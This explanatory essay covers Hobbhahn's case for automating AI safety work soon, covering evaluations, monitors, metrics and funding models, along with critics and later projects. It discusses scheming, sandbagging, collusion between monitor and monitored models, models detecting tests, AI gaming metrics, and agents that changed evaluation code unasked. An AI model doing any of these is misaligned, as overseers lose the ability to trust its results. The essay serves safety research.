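# Marius Hobbhahn's argument for automating AI safety work as soon as possible

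## The case Hobbhahn made in April 2025 for starting at once

Marius Hobbhahn is the co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, which is the covert, strategic pursuit of a goal their developers did not intend. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo evaluates models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, and also builds software that monitors coding agents. On 26 April 2025 Hobbhahn published *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that safety teams should already be handing work to AI systems and preparing to hand over much more. He wrote it as a personal post, not as Apollo's position, and called it "fairly quick and dirty". The post contains no experiments, and several of the premises he argues from are forecasts. He hoped that people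 with more expertise would write better and narrower versions.

Hobbhahn uses "AI safety work" broadly to cover alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), evaluations (tests of what a system can do or tends to do), the monitoring of running systems, and computer security. The term also covers control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of a system that might be scheming. Capabilities research, by contrast, makes AI systems more capable.

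### Earlier plans, and the agents of spring 2025

AI companies had wanted to hand alignment research to AI for some years. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* explained why in August 2022. It said that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working as systems grew more capable, and that finding one looked very difficult. OpenAI therefore aimed for a more modest goal, a system good enough to speed up alignment research and help people align its successors. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it. The company admitted that its models could not yet do this, but thought it "important to get started ahead of time".

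A year later OpenAI turned the idea into a programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", with a four-year deadline and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reached a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic premise. It argued that a definitive solution could take many years, and that because of competition, developers can't count on being able to wait for one before using early human-level systems for safety research and other work. Hobbhahn acknowledged that many people had written about automating safety work before him, and added the argument that it should start as soon as possible.

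So it matters what AI could do in April 2025. The best measurements concerned agents, meaning AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked with 170 tasks in software and machine learning, most of which skilled people had completed against the clock. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

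$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time people needed, *h* and *β* are numbers fitted to each agent, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the agent's "50% time horizon". OpenAI's o3, then among the strongest models, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks half the time, but *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that it could reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. The drop is so steep because, with *β* near 1, the formula gives the odds of success as *h* divided by *t*. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which require a task a quarter as long as one the model completes half the time.

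Two other findings by Kwa and colleagues are particularly relevant to safety work. Agents did worse on "messy" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. Outside contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's own maintainers to fix the same problems, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. METR, the evaluation organisation behind the study, therefore advises readers in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire. If the same ratio holds inside a safety team, o3's 110 minutes correspond to between 6 and 22 minutes of work by a researcher who knows the code.

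That workforce was modest but improving fast. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put its growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024.

### From "eventually" to "now"

Hobbhahn first argues that people will almost certainly have to automate some safety work, and potentially most of it, at some point. He gives three premises:

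1. Safety work is already neglected compared with capabilities work.
2. AI will take over capabilities work.
3. People will find it hard to make superhuman systems safe without help from AI.

There is little doubt that AI safety work is neglected. A funder's rough, undated estimate in *About me and Manifund* puts spending on frontier AI at about 1,000 times spending on AI safety. Hobbhahn's other premise, that capabilities work would be automated, was a forecast. In January 2025, in *What's the short timeline plan?*, he had given 2027 as his median date for an AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading company, and 2028 for companies running between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. If both premises hold, the gap widens because automation multiplies the labour going into capabilities but not into safety.

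The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Hobbhahn thanks for conversations that informed the post, describes the same situation as two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI labour produces more capable AI. In the safety loop, AI labour improves the methods for keeping AI safe, which lets people safely use more capable AI. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

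The conclusion that people have to automate safety work also depends on an assumption the three premises leave out, that somebody will build superhuman systems on roughly the current schedule. Hobbhahn had made it explicit in *What's the short timeline plan?*, where he assumed for the sake of caution that nobody would be willing to stop racing. Others reject the conclusion because they reject the schedule. Carlsmith understands the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to expect AI labour to stay unhelpful or unsafe until people, probably with enhanced abilities, have made radical progress on alignment, and to want a long pause in the meantime.

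None of this yet says when to begin. For that Hobbhahn has a separate set of reasons, all about the stretch of time before AI systems match a top researcher and the moment they do, when a company could run many thousands of copies at once:

4. *A short period may decide a great deal.* He finds it plausible that a span of three months to three years will largely determine whether AI turns out to be the best or the worst technology ever built.
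5. *AI cannot hurry everything.* Improvements to hardware and physical security can take months or years. So can changing a company's habits, especially from those of a start-up to something closer to a military's. A safety method that needs a huge training run needs computing power at the very time everyone else in the company wants it, and so needs allies in the company beforehand.
6. *Different tasks become automatable at different times.* He expects AI to take on much of the technical work in evaluations and monitoring before it can help much with threat modelling, the work of setting out how harm could come about.
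7. *Some safety techniques depend on earlier ones.* A model that recognises a test may behave well for its duration or hide what it is able to do, so teams need a way to measure that recognition before they can believe the test. Likewise, a company that uses one model to check another first needs grounds for trusting the checker.

The decisive period comes from *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a scenario Hobbhahn had published on 31 January 2025. In it, the transition from transformative AI to superintelligence takes six months to three years. War, misuse, seizures of power and rogue AI all become serious possibilities at about the same time, while AI companies can barely handle the systems they already have. Hobbhahn concluded that more people should switch to "triage mode" as the evidence for short timelines grew. He doubted the value of work without a clear route to impact within one year,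 and the April post applies the same urgency to safety research.

### Why not build the system first and then ask it?

Hobbhahn has three objections to the alternative of building a human-level AI researcher and telling it to "solve alignment", which he calls the naive version of automated safety work. First, people would not know whether the system shared their goals, and giving it the problem could mean giving it power they could not take back. Second, the instruction is too vague, and narrower problems would specify more clearly what people want. Third, the answer might be so complicated that people could not judge it unless they had already thought hard about how to measure a plan's quality.

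Some people did talk about the plan in nearly these terms. In the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, who co-led OpenAI's effort, described training a roughly human-level alignment researcher and then asking it to work out how to align superintelligence. But OpenAI's written programme also included automated searches for bad behaviour and the deliberate training of misaligned models to check that the team's methods would catch them, so Hobbhahn's criticism applies more to the slogan than to the programme.

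The oldest of his objections was about judging the answer. In 2022 OpenAI said it believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, and the discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, published the same year, was largely about whether that is true. One commenter supposed that 2<sup>200</sup> texts of a given length look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2<sup>100</sup> of those would actually work. A system that picks at random among the promising ones would then find a working one with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>, and selecting harder for texts that look promising wouldn't help. Another commenter replied to a similar counting argument in the same thread that it would apply just as well to human authors, so it must be missing whatever lets people do good research at all. That commenter placed alignment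 somewhere between mathematics, where recognising a good answer is far easier than finding one, and fields that depend on complicated judgement.

Hobbhahn's objection doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it assumes only that judging AI-made research takes preparation, and OpenAI itself was counting on AI to assist the reviewers. The difficulty of judging research also varies with the kind of research. Four days after Hobbhahn's post, Carlsmith argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research* for being especially optimistic about work that experiments or formal methods can check.

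### Getting ready, and using AI today

A team could follow the advice to prepare for AI that can do safety work without following the advice to use AI for safety work today, or the reverse. Hobbhahn's reasons do not support the two equally.

The decisive period is a reason to prepare. A team that expects a chaotic 2027 should write its tests and settle its procedures in 2025, but that expectation is no reason to have a 2025 model write them. The same goes for the things AI can't speed up. Better security, a more cautious company culture and an early claim on computing power would all be worth having even if AI never did any safety research. They are also mostly outside the post's proposals, which are technical.

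The case for using AI today depends almost entirely on AI gaining different abilities at different times. Hobbhahn argues that if some tasks can already be automated, a team that waits loses the progress it could have made, and the next system is less safe than it would have been with that progress. The argument assumes that the models of April 2025 could do some safety tasks well enough to justify the time people spent on setup and checking, and it is a good argument wherever that is true. Hobbhahn asserts this from experience and does not measure it. METR's figures make it believable for short tasks that are quick to check. An agent that fails one time in five is tolerable when a script or a glance catches the failure, but much less useful when the failure looks like a research finding. Hobbhahn made a similar distinction. He thought AI could already run many procedures that people had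 designed, but was "much more skeptical" that it could take over the research itself.

Some safety techniques depend on earlier ones, so a team has reason to start early on the work that later work will build on. The same dependence is also a reason to delay giving safety work to an AI assistant, since its work is of little use until somebody has built the tests that justify trusting it.

### Obsolete work and a lead for defence

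Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good at safety research as top people to make almost all of the preparation obsolete, or "bitter-lessoned". The term refers to computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods running on more computing power tend to overtake what people build in by hand. Hobbhahn still advises preparing because the work only has to provide a head start of "at least a few months/years", so that system N can help secure system N+1 immediately.

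Tools for automating safety work can be worth building early even if they soon become obsolete. Suppose a new system arrives every six months, and a team needs three months to build the tests and tools that put it to work on safety, even with the system's help. A team that hasn't prepared loses half of every interval, while one that has prepared loses none, even if it later throws the tools away. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* supports early building with a rough calculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He imagines, "quite optimistically", one year in which AI makes safety work three times as fast and another at ten times, with half the benefit lost to integration delays and other frictions. That would still leave about six extra years' worth of research. Avoiding any part of the loss by preparing would be worth a lot of human labour now.

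The answer weakens as the three months shrink. If the new system can build its own tools in an afternoon, preparing saves the team only that afternoon. This is a real possibility for software, which is most of what Hobbhahn wants people to build, but much less likely for hardware, company habits and claims on computing power. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* allows that some R&D-heavy projects may be worth postponing until agents can carry out the plans.

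Human judgement about what to work on probably keeps its value longer than code. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, published the same month as Hobbhahn's post, makes this case for unfinished theoretical work, which can direct the AIs that later do research even if no person ever completes it. In 2022, a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* made a similar point, that people who are good at alignment research know what to look for when they train an AI to do it.

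The chain from N to N+1 also depends on system N being both useful and safe. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn's two minimum conditions are that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, say tenfold, is not successfully scheming and that nobody can steal the model. Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the range of abilities where AI can help a great deal but cannot yet disempower humanity. He warns that this range may not exist, or that companies may pass through it too fast for it to matter. Starting early would not solve a similar problem that OpenAI listed in 2022 among the limits of its own plan: any model capable enough to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless people had aligned it properly first.

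Where the sweet spot does exist, Hobbhahn wants companies to "maintain a lead for the defense". They would use each new system for safety work before using it to advance capabilities, and would give early access to safety teams, people working on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and trusted outside partners. A company may feel it doesn't have time for this. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, at least three developers are within six months of one another, and the company for which Hobbhahn sketched his January plan would accept a delay of three months at most. Under those conditions, a safety team can't expect the company to hold a new model back from capabilities work while the team learns to use it, so most of the lead would have to come from work that was ready when the model finished training.

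## What Hobbhahn proposed that safety teams build

Hobbhahn separates pipeline automation from research automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people have already worked out, adapting it slightly to each case. In research automation, AI takes over the research itself, including choosing ideas and designing experiments. He thought the models of April 2025 were ready only for pipeline work, so his proposals for research automation are mostly preparation.

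### From running a procedure to doing the research

He expects a pipeline to develop in five steps. First, a team automates a simple protocol that its experts already follow. Second, it makes the protocol more sophisticated. Third, it gives the model more of the experts' knowledge, through documents to read or search or through further training. Fourth, agents build large parts of new techniques while people keep most of the conceptual work. Fifth, agents also do the narrow conceptual work, while people steer them and check the results. The pace will vary a lot, because people have developed much better protocols in some fields than in others.

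Research automation should look broadly similar across fields. Hobbhahn expects it to go through these stages:

| What AI can do | Must people scope the project well? | Quality of its new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Basic help, such as extending a list of examples or answering simple questions | People run the project | No good ones |
| Projects of 30 minutes, with some design decisions | Yes | Mostly useless |
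| Projects of 4 hours, with some decisions | Yes | Hit-and-miss |
| Projects of 8 hours or more, with some decisions | No | Pretty useful |
| Projects of months, with almost all decisions | No | As good as a top researcher's |

This ladder combines the length of a project, the vagueness of the brief and the quality of the ideas, which need not improve together. METR's time horizons measure only length, mostly on tasks with clear success criteria. On length alone, o3's time horizon of 110 minutes put it between the 30-minute and 4-hour stages, but an agent can work for hours on a well-specified experiment and still have poor ideas about what to try next. In a follow-up post of April 2026, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn similarly found models much worse at conceptual reasoning than he had expected from their skill at coding.

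### Evaluations, from written questions to a colony of agents

Hobbhahn's most detailed proposal is for evaluations. In 2022, Anthropic researchers showed that language models could write large sets of questions about what a model tends to do. By 2025, this was the normal way to produce simple question-and-answer tests, and Hobbhahn describes his plan as the obvious continuation.

A team worried that AI agents conceal their mistakes could use the 2022 method to generate thousands of questions about what a model would do after making one. In Hobbhahn's first step, the pipeline instead generates a complex environment, such as a simulated office where the agent has files, tools and a mistake to report. In the second, the team improves the model that builds these environments by showing it good existing evaluations or training it on them. In the third, "eval agents" work around the clock to build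 and improve environments from a high-level description. He imagines a "colony" of them maintaining a million complex scenarios. People still do the threat modelling at this stage, which includes deciding to test for concealment. In the fourth step, the agents do that too.

Hobbhahn thinks specialised AI systems could reach the third step at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research in general. His reason is that building evaluations is a narrower skill and easier to formalise, though he offers this as an impression from his own work. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes failures in automated evaluation design to a mismatch between ordinary code generation and the specialised reasoning that the task requires. This supports building a specialised system, but it doesn't suggest that the skill is easy.

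A tool from late 2025 shows how well the plan works when people still choose the threats. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a researcher specifies a behaviour and agents write scenarios meant to bring it out, play the user and the tools, and score each transcript from 1 to 10. The team produced tests of four behaviours for 16 models in a few days. To check the scoring, it instructed models to display ten quirks and compared their scores with those of the same models uninstructed. The agents that ran and judged the tests could not see the instructions. The scores clearly separated the two versions for nine of the quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model already showed just as much. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

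These results are good, but the team had refined the judge's prompts on that model's mistakes. A quirk that a model is instructed to display is also probably easier to detect than a tendency it has reason to hide.

Quality is a bigger obstacle than cost in going from a few hundred scenarios to a million. *AutoEnv* (2025), which studies how agents learn, reports generating environments for about $4 each. A million would cost roughly $4 million at that price, although realistic safety tests would presumably cost more. But when a model also wrote the themes, only 60% of 75 environments passed every validation stage. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' values, an automated pipeline with one agent for testing and another for repairs produced 450 candidate environments. Human psychologists then audited them for realism and consistency, and 394 remained after the audit and the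 removal of duplicates. Nobody can audit a million scenarios that way, so the colony would need automatic quality checks that people have reason to trust.

Hobbhahn also argues that an AI can build a propensity test for a more capable model, since it only has to set up a situation and observe. He expects capability tests to be harder, but thinks an AI might be able to write tasks it can't solve itself if a program can verify the answers. The argument about propensity tests holds only if the stronger model doesn't recognise the test. Anthropic says that models can often tell from artificial details that they are being tested, and a weaker builder is likely to leave more of those details in. Anthropic's remedy is to run the test with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

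In 2025 Hobbhahn discussed evaluations and red-teaming in nearly the same terms. By April 2026 he thought evaluations were harder to scale, because a red team can count the failures it finds, while somebody has to judge whether an evaluation is realistic and valid. He now suggested combining a large library of realistic situations with a list of failure modes and having agents turn the combinations into tests. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026*, evaluations had become the second priority of its scheming research because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Adding more scenarios or improving them would not remove this limitation.

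### What holds back the other fields

Red-teaming means searching for situations in which a model misbehaves. Hobbhahn expects it to go through much the same stages as evaluations, ending with agents that devise new search methods. He considers it easier to automate than general AI research because the task is structured and has a clear objective.

Monitoring also has a clear objective, which is to flag bad actions. Hobbhahn thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of varied, realistic environments, since people too often test monitors in narrow settings that favour the monitor. Ideally, the task would be complicated but the misbehaviour would be easy to verify afterwards, for instance by checking whether a file contains a certain piece of text. He would then train the monitor against an AI opponent that keeps improving and use it on ordinary models without such training, which should leave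 a margin of safety. With the right setup, he thinks a team could spend $1 million or more and see steady gains in the F1 score, which is high only when a monitor catches most bad actions and raises few false alarms. He also expects monitoring to benefit early from research automation. Much of the work is trying different prompts, training data and combinations of monitors, and better execution could bring a lot of progress with "almost zero novel insights".

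Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has some very easy parts and some very hard ones. Once people have settled a conceptual question, AI can do the repetitive work that follows, such as labelling thousands of internal features by the inputs that activate them. It could also soon try small variations on a known method. Improving one step of a method and comparing the results rigorously is harder, and inventing a new paradigm is much harder still. Researchers can't delegate that until they know how to tell whether a new approach is any good, and as Hobbhahn understands it, they have struggled with this for five years. Judging results is already a problem for more routine work. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the speaker said that by 2025 the bottleneck had shifted from running the agents' experiments to reviewing and trusting them. In response,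 that team built a second agent to evaluate the first one's plan, code and findings.

Hobbhahn expects automation to help least, for now, with scalable oversight, the science of deep learning and work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* defines scalable oversight as the problem of designing supervision that scales with the intelligence of the supervised systems. Hobbhahn thinks scalable oversight is limited mostly by a lack of concepts, and the other two fields exist to produce insight, so faster execution helps less. He expects many projects in these fields to be harder to automate than the typical capabilities project. If he is right, automation could widen the gap between capabilities and safety there even if safety teams adopt it as quickly as capabilities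 teams do.

### A pipeline that is ready on release day

Hobbhahn wants safety teams in every field to build pipelines that they can plug a new model into the day it becomes available, improving safety immediately. He compares these to AI code editors such as Cursor, which get better as soon as a better model comes out. He guesses that AI developers already have similar pipelines for capabilities, for example to produce a smaller, cheaper version of each new model.

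His worked example concerns a model that will do safety work under the supervision of a trusted monitor. The team writes all the tests and procedures in advance. When the model arrives, it goes through them in order:

1. It checks that the model isn't sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests.
2. It establishes that the model can itself serve as a trusted monitor, which includes testing whether it would collude with a model it is supposed to watch. Failing that, it shows that a smaller model it already trusts can monitor the new one.
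3. It runs evaluations that give some confidence that the model is not egregiously misaligned.
4. It puts the model to work, with a trusted monitor watching, on prepared jobs such as red-teaming, writing propensity tests, building better environments for monitors or looking for security holes.

Hobbhahn suggests using further training or red-teaming to check for sandbagging, though nobody can yet do this with certainty. Even with a prepared pipeline, people still have to decide whether the results are good enough to proceed.

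Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another, comes fairly close to such a pipeline. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that version 3.0 lets researchers adjust the auditor and its target separately. Its set of scenarios grows between model releases, with 70 new ones in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). Using a new model as the target teaches the team about that model, but the immediate gain Hobbhahn describes comes from using it as the auditor, since it might find problems that its predecessor missed.

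Audit results also changed substantially when Gupta and colleagues had different models run the same scenarios. For one planted quirk, the gap between the quirky model and the normal one was about six points with most auditors, but one point with GPT-5. A team that upgrades its auditor therefore has to rerun the old tests before it can tell whether the target has changed.

### Metrics and project lists

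Hobbhahn expects that once agents can carry out research, safety researchers will spend their time steering many of them and will have to judge thousands of proposals with little time to understand each. He therefore wants researchers to develop a large set of metrics now that resist gaming and overfitting, because an AI may overclaim or manipulate its results on purpose.

Anthropic compares the problem to a student whose teacher is less intelligent, and who learns to write answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are wrong. Choosing among many proposals causes trouble even when nobody cheats. Let *R* be a proposal's score, *R\** its true quality and *E* the error in the score:

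$$R = R^* + E$$

If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves around zero, with spreads σ and τ, the expected quality of a proposal with score *R* is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,R$$

With σ and τ both equal to 1, the best of 1,000 proposals will score about 4.6, and its true quality will average 2.3. With a worse metric, where τ is 3, the winner will score about 10, but its true quality will average only 1. An AI that games the metric widens this gap by deliberately raising *E*. Hobbhahn therefore wants teams to dedicate people and procedures to working out how a model might be gaming a metric. A commenter on his post suggested managing metrics like published software, with numbered versions, a private portion of each test for detecting drift, and human checks on 1 to 2% of results.

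He also wants researchers to write down well-scoped empirical projects that they can later hand to AI. Where they expect automation to have a strong effect, they might write proposals instead of doing the projects themselves. This works better for research that splits into many parallel experiments than for research where each result determines the next question.

Lists of projects already existed, but they were for people. In March 2025 Hobbhahn announced *100 concrete projects and open problems in evals*, which he and his collaborators had compiled over four months with contributions from more than 20 experts. The document itself, *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, was meant to offer ideas that a newcomer could carry out in a few days or weeks, which is beyond the 4-hour stage on Hobbhahn's ladder. Before a model at the 30-minute stage could take on such projects,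 somebody would have to do a good part of the research by breaking them into much smaller pieces and defining success for each.

### Testing whether more money buys more safety

Hobbhahn wants safety methods that reliably improve with more computing power, as the initial training of language models does. Some useful work will never scale this way. Writing a better specification of how a model should behave, for example, gives a small one-off gain. He asks which method could turn $1 billion of computing power into a predictable increase in safety. By May 2026 his organisation, Apollo Research, had taken up a $10–100 million version of the question for monitors of coding agents, according to its *From Research to Product*.

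To find such methods, he suggests setting up focused research organisations, each built around automating one safety idea. Convergent Research's *About FROs* describes this type of organisation as a time-limited non-profit, run like a start-up, that pursues measurable milestones fixed in advance. In Hobbhahn's example, a funder provides $2.5 million. Staff cost $1 million, experiments take $1.1 million of computing power, and the remaining $400,000 pays for a final test of whether the method scales. The test is a series of runs, each with twice the budget of the one before, up to $200,000. In thousands of dollars, the last six cost

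$$6.25 + 12.5 + 25 + 50 + 100 + 200 = 393.75$$

Still smaller runs at the start would bring the total towards 400, so the largest run takes about half the money. Two methods with invented results show why it is worth the expense:

| Cost of the run | $6,250 | $12,500 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws found by method A | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 | 57 |
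| Distinct flaws found by method B | 10 | 18 | 25 | 29 | 31 | 32 |

A funder who stopped at $50,000 would choose method B. In the two larger runs, B almost stops improving, while A's count keeps growing with the square root of the spending. If that continued, a $2 million run of A would find about 180 flaws. Hobbhahn would increase the funding for a curve like A's, and for one like B's he would close the organisation or try again with a similar budget. He doesn't say how steep the curve has to be. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* he proposes that the funder and researchers agree beforehand on the condition for further funding. If the researchers meet it, a first grant of about $5 million leads to one of $14 million. If four more data points then show little or no loss of returns, the third grant is $108 million, of which $100 million pays for running the pipeline.

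A rising count of flaws on the vertical axis means more safety only if the flaws are real and matter, and if somebody fixes them. One measure Hobbhahn suggested was the number of distinct, "egregiously misaligned" features that interpretability tools find inside a model, as judged by an expert. A commenter questioned what this number would mean, since even a well-aligned model has to recognise terrible behaviour and so presumably has features that represent it. In that case, a bigger budget would turn up more of these features even in a safe model, and the curve would rise without any gain in safety.

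Hobbhahn concedes that researchers may game all of these metrics. If that keeps happening, he says, it is useful negative evidence and the funder should probably stop the programme. But the funder can only notice the gaming if it has a second measure of safety that nobody has used to improve the pipeline.

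## How others answered and acted, from 2025 to early 2026

The comment with the most votes under Hobbhahn's post, by "the gears to ascension", was also about checking. The commenter wanted researchers to look for questions whose answers people can reliably check, such as theorems, and hoped several programmes of theoretical alignment research would benefit. They also compared current models to actors playing a character, and worried that somebody might make a catastrophic mistake by outsourcing work that is hard to check.

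Another commenter, "plex", agreed but warned that if people automate empirical alignment research but not its theoretical and philosophical foundations, they will probably start recursive self-improvement without any framework that could hold up to superintelligence. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build ever more capable successors. plex thought automated interpretability was especially likely to cause this. plex didn't explain why in the comment, but understanding better how models work inside could also help people, or other AIs, improve them.

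Both commenters wanted theory to come early. Hobbhahn expected people to keep doing most of the conceptual work until late in the process, after AI had taken over much of the technical work.

### Three grades of research

How serious this conflict is depends on which kinds of research people can judge. Carlsmith distinguishes three grades, from easiest to hardest to evaluate:

- *Number-go-up research* has a clear quantitative measure of success, such as the speed of a program.
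- *Normal science* gets feedback from experiments, but people have to interpret the results. An example would be testing whether a monitor trained on one kind of sabotage also catches another.
- *Conceptual research* has little to go on except people thinking about it. Arguments about how a superintelligence would behave are mostly of this kind.

Carlsmith places much of alignment research in the middle grade. He is optimistic about automating this part because people have a good record of evaluating normal science, though he considers it harder to judge than number-go-up work. He is also optimistic about formal methods, which puts his view close to that of "the gears to ascension". But checking a proof by computer doesn't establish that the theorem is the right one. Resolution, a non-profit set up in 2026 to automate theoretical alignment research, suggests that choosing good definitions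 may be the hardest part of mathematics.

For the remaining, conceptual work, Carlsmith proposes using automated empirical researchers to improve the methods of evaluation. For example, to test whether people can judge a difficult argument with the help of an AI critic, a team could take questions with known answers, have one model argue for wrong answers, and count how often a person with a critic spots the error. Automated researchers could run thousands of variations and keep the methods that work best, which people could then apply to conceptual research.

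This is a good reason to begin with the empirical work, but the last step is uncertain. A method that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them, and Carlsmith acknowledges that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. His proposal also answers plex only if the improved methods arrive before AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, so it matters a great deal which research speeds up first.

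Carlsmith gives another reason to prepare, which directly supports Hobbhahn's argument. Even a capable model that isn't scheming could do poor alignment research because the field has few examples to learn from, or because nobody has done the tedious work of building the right tools, interfaces and training. He calls the second problem "shlep-scarcity". Much of the work Hobbhahn wants safety teams to do is of this kind.

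### Coordinal Research and the case for working outside the labs

Jacques Thibodeau, an independent safety researcher, replied to Hobbhahn that he and others were already trying to build an organisation to automate safety work. He was also mentoring a project in which AI agents tried variants of sparse autoencoders and automatically ran a standard benchmark on each. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into separate features.

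"purple fire" asked whether a new organisation would achieve more than the same people working at a major AI company. Thibodeau thought some of this work should happen outside the major AI companies, as it already did in evaluations and interpretability. An outside group could help every safety organisation and independent researcher, and it wouldn't have a team training frontier models "down the hall". "purple fire" replied that automation differs from those fields because it needs frontier models, a lot of computing power and good tools, so an individual might do better to join a company's safety team first. Thibodeau thought the bottleneck was instead the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, which could take more than two years to set up. He believed a current model with good enough scaffolding could match the next generation.

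Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, a machine-learning engineer, tried to build this at a start-up, Coordinal Research. Its pitch to donors described two products. One would help a researcher turn an idea into a detailed specification and a first version of the code. The other would take a research plan, read the background material, write the software, evaluate the experiments and produce a report. The founders were spending roughly $100 on each research target of reasonable size, not counting specialised chips. *Assuring Trustworthy Reasoning of Automated AI Safety Research*, a separate funding bid by Thibodeau, cites Hobbhahn's post among the works that make automation central to AI safety strategy.

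Mehta's account on the funding platform Manifund shows $125,062 in donations to Coordinal, including one of $85,000. The founders then dropped their plan for a non-profit and set up a company, because they expected a company to be easier to scale. They split in October 2025. In early 2026, Mehta made a last attempt to show what the system could do.

Part of that attempt was a web application in which a researcher could paste a plan and start a run. A friend who tried it in February couldn't work out how to use it. The other part, improving the scaffolding, went much better. RE-Bench is a METR benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution. In about a month, and with about $30,000 of computing power, Mehta's improvements raised Claude Sonnet 4's average score from 0.547 to 1.624, excluding outliers.

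This supports Thibodeau's claim that scaffolding can make up for a weaker model, but the advantage was brief. Newer models soon matched or beat the result, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took over the functions of several tools Mehta had built. RE-Bench tests machine-learning engineering aimed at raising a score, the kind of work Carlsmith considers easiest to automate, so the result is limited evidence of whether the system could do safety research.

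Mehta asked the funder Coefficient Giving for $1 million for a year. It declined in April 2026, citing too little research experience, and Mehta stopped work on the company. Mehta attributes the failure partly to personal mistakes, such as taking on too much and showing the work to others too late. Another reason Mehta gives is that AI companies build most tools of this kind anyway, and faster than an outsider can. "purple fire" was therefore right to expect difficulties, though access to models was not the main one.

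Coefficient Giving later granted Resolution $160 million, 160 times the sum it had refused Coordinal. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks, and $108 million is guaranteed while $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's founders come from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. The comparison suggests that Coordinal's main obstacle was its lack of a research reputation rather than its position outside the labs.

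Resolution says it is staying independent because it may need to warn the public loudly if it finds only obstacles to alignment, and because its founders think safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. But it expects companies to hold back some of their best models for long periods and share them only with organisations that have invested in security. Access to models may therefore matter more in 2026 than it did when "purple fire" raised the issue.

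### Small tools for unfamiliar code

A list of short projects that came out of the mentoring programme SPAR later in 2025 was much less ambitious. The projects were meant to take between a week and three months each, and together to make coding agents better at running safety experiments. The contributors had noticed that agents made small errors with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, such as using an option that some versions lack. Agents also often misunderstood the purpose and structure of the specialised libraries that interpretability researchers use.

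One remedy was a "package guide", a manual based on mistakes that agents make. An agent reads the documentation, tries a range of tasks and writes down what went wrong and how it fixed it. A new agent then attempts the tasks using only the guide, and its mistakes go into the next version. The contributors produced a few such guides with Claude 3.7 and Cursor.

They also proposed fixed sandboxes, in which a person who knows the field sets up all the code for an experiment and the agent may change only certain files. For sparse autoencoders, the agent might alter the architecture or the training objective but not the evaluation. The sandbox restricts agents because they had sometimes changed evaluation code without being asked. They weren't necessarily trying to cheat, since an agent that fixes a data shape error can accidentally change what the test measures, making the score too high or too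 low.

Protecting the evaluation files takes little effort and helps defend against this, and it would be worth doing even if every model were honest. But it doesn't stop one of many variants from scoring well by luck.

The contributors thought benchmarks deserved particular priority, since without them it would be hard to tell whether the guides helped. Existing benchmarks tested agents on popular libraries. A safety version might begin with writing a function that prints the shape of one layer's output, continue with training a small interpretability tool, and end with reproducing a whole paper.

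A recent METR study had found that AI assistance didn't help experienced developers on codebases they already knew well. The contributors saw this as a reason to build their tools. METR listed complicated code and experts' unwritten knowledge among the likely causes, and guides can address both.

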